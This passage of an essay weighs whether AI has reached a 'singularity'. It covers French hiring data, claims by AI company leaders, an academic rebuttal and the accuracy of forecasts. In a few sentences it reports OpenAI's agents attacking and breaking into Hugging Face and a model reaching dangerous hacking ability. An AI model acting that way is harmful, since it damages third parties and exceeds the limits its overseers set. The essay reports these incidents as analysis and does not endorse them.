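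Hiring in France shows a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (Banque de France, October 2026), combined government records of people starting and leaving jobs with the bank's survey of firms. According to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*, hiring of people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts fell 28 percent between November 2022 and March 2026 in the most exposed occupations and 7.5 percent in the least exposed. This amounts to about 75,000 fewer hires a year in the exposed occupations, which include translators, journalists and some business analysts.

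Young people in those occupations have also become less likely to leave. The number of permanent contracts ending fell 23 percent, compared with 6 percent in the least exposed occupations. An occupation that used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100 would now hire 72 and lose 77. It would shrink by only five a year, but anyone looking for a first job there would find 28 percent fewer openings. This helps explain why the Banque de France found no significant difference in total employment between firms that use AI intensively and other firms.

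DG Trésor, the French Treasury's economics department, concludes that studies can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. World output is growing at about its usual 3 percent a year, far below the 19 percent in Christiano's test for a slow takeoff. So far, daily life and the wider economy haven't changed abruptly. This is evidence against the view that they would change as quickly as benchmark scores, but it is very little evidence against forecasts that begin with AI automating its own research.

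Mathematics has changed much more abruptly, probably because it needs so little diffusion. Noah Smith's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026) quotes Patel, who recalls that a model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, while in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. A proof doesn't require a factory, and once someone has checked it, the problem is solved even for mathematicians who refuse to use AI.

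### Whether an explosion is the right thing to worry about

Smith, an economist who writes a popular newsletter, doubts that the debate over an intelligence explosion deserves so much attention and suggests that it may be the wrong way to frame AI safety. Almost every discussion of AI safety he comes across in San Francisco or on technology blogs is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it.

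He first summarises the evidence on each side. The evidence against an explosion comes from the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that AI progress has sped up but find that each unit of progress takes more research spending than the last. In support of an explosion, Patel argues that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI suddenly became very good because it could practise thousands of times on problems whose answers a computer can check.

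Two events in 2026 give some support to Smith's doubt. Mythos reached a dangerous level of hacking ability and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, both without an intelligence explosion. Both cases depended on how capable the AI was and how well its developer controlled it. Settling the argument about returns to research would not show whether a given model was safe to use.

The faster AI improves, the less time people have to respond. If AI advanced at ten times its old pace, a parliament that took two years to pass a law would see what used to be twenty years of progress in that time. Speed also affects whether rivals can keep up with the leader. An intelligence explosion would make most of the problems with AI harder to solve, but many of them exist without one.

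### "We are now, like, in the singularity"

Several people who lead AI companies say the Singularity has begun or nearly begun. Altman wrote in 2025 that "the takeoff has started". On a podcast released on July 25, 2026, he said, "We're now, like, in the singularity", and added that he had been waiting for it his whole life, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). Elon Musk has made the same claim since January, Axios reported. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, says humanity is in "the foothills of the singularity".

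Vinge saw the Singularity as the point where minds smarter than humans make the old ways of predicting the future useless. The singularity in Altman's 2025 essay is much closer to Kurzweil's idea than to Vinge's. Altman writes that "the singularity happens bit by bit" and that exponential progress looks vertical ahead and flat behind, but is "one smooth curve". He expects people in the 2030s to still love their families, play games and swim in lakes, even though much else will be wildly different. He thinks living through it will probably feel "impressive but manageable".

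The essay also says that humanity is "past the event horizon". In physics, an event horizon is the boundary around a black hole from which nothing can return, and someone falling into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing it. Read this way, Altman is saying that the process can't be reversed. That could be true without anything having become impossible to understand. (It could also be false. OpenAI stopped training its strongest models twice in the following year.)

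Vinge probably wouldn't have accepted "bit by bit". In *Peri-Singular*, the writer and inventor Mark Pesce recalls a dinner about six years after Vinge's 1993 talk, at which Pesce suggested that the run-up to the Singularity would be fairly long. "You're a GRADUALIST!" Vinge roared. Pesce, who is still more or less a gradualist, points out that mass extinctions which look instantaneous in the geological record took thousands of years or more, and wonders what the "blink of an eye" in Vinge's theory would look like to people in the middle of it. This is a good reason not to expect the Singularity to feel sudden from day to day. But if any sufficiently important change counts as a Singularity when seen from far enough away, then the Industrial Revolution was one too.

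Musk's reason is that AI is "already superhuman at many things". Pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic in the 1970s, so superhuman ability at particular tasks can't be enough. Hassabis's reference to foothills is the easiest to defend, because it implies that the Singularity is still ahead. It also fits Vinge's prediction that the Singularity would loom larger until the idea became commonplace. All three men have a commercial interest in people believing that their technology is about to change everything, and Altman spoke within days of OpenAI disclosing the Hugging Face attack.

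Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter of the University of Sydney rejected Altman's claim the following week in *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026). They say a Singularity requires a machine to improve itself repeatedly and to exceed human intelligence, and they argue that language models do neither.

On the first point, Riemer and Peter note that a model's weights don't change while people use it. The model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. A smarter model requires a new training run, which people start and supply with data. This is correct, but Good's argument requires only that a machine design a better one, not that it change itself while running, and Anthropic's models already help to build their successors. Riemer and Peter make a stronger point when they say that people still run the process of improvement. Axios likewise notes that humans still choose the research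 goals, check the results and oversee the computers, so AI hasn't reached full recursive self-improvement.

Their second objection is that it makes no sense to ask whether humans or machines are more intelligent, because intelligence can't be measured on a single scale. AI is far better than people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can do. This is a good answer to Musk. It works less well against Good, who avoided the problem by defining his machine as better than any human at every intellectual activity. No current AI meets that definition, but one that did would surpass people by any measure of intelligence. An AI also wouldn't need to meet it to speed up AI research.

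### What forecasters' mistakes can show

Vinge's claim about prediction could be right even if daily life changes slowly. If the old models are failing, forecasts should be getting worse, and at first sight they look terrible. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport (2026) wrote in September that superintelligence is many key innovations away and may not be possible. Kokotajlo, who can read the same papers and use the same AI models, expects it in 2027.

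People also change their forecasts quickly. In April 2026, Hassabis thought AGI was very likely within five years. The Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 reported in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026) that he said three to five years in June and two to three in October. The middle of his range moved 14 months earlier in four months, from about June 2030 to about April 2029. A few weeks later, the AI Futures group moved its dates much earlier too.

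Wide disagreement shows that many forecasters must be wrong, but what they disagree about could still be predictable. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (people with a record of successful predictions) gave AI only a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the mathematical olympiad by 2025. Christiano and Yudkowsky had both given it a better chance, and AI did reach that score by then. Williams adds that a scenario Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about AI up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well. A few successes could be luck, and people remember the forecasters who were right. Still, if AI had become unpredictable in Vinge's sense, following the field closely shouldn't have helped anyone predict it.

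Rapid revision of forecasts isn't good evidence for unpredictability. Someone who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because if they could, they would already have made it. Hassabis moved his date in the same direction twice, which looks more like catching up after being too cautious than facing the unknowable. If he had moved it from 2030 to 2045 and back to 2028, that would be better evidence for Vinge's view.

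Most of these forecasts are also about when AGI or superintelligence will arrive, whereas Vinge's claim is about the world afterwards. Smith (2025) wrote in *My thoughts on AI safety* that asking what a superintelligence would do is like ants five million years ago asking what humans would do to their anthills. Nobody can test that comparison until a superintelligence exists. Doubt about the arrival date is ordinary doubt about a technology, like people's doubt about human flight in 1900.

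Better evidence supports the weaker version of Vinge's claim, that forecasts which assume human working speed fail first. The burst of solved mathematical problems in 2026 was far above the trend of earlier decades, and the research speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic surprised even the AI Futures group. In both cases, forecasts went wrong where AI had begun to do the researchers' work. Forecasts about life outside research have done better. Altman predicted in 2025 that AI would produce new insights in 2026 while people went on living much as before, and a year and a half later both parts look about right.
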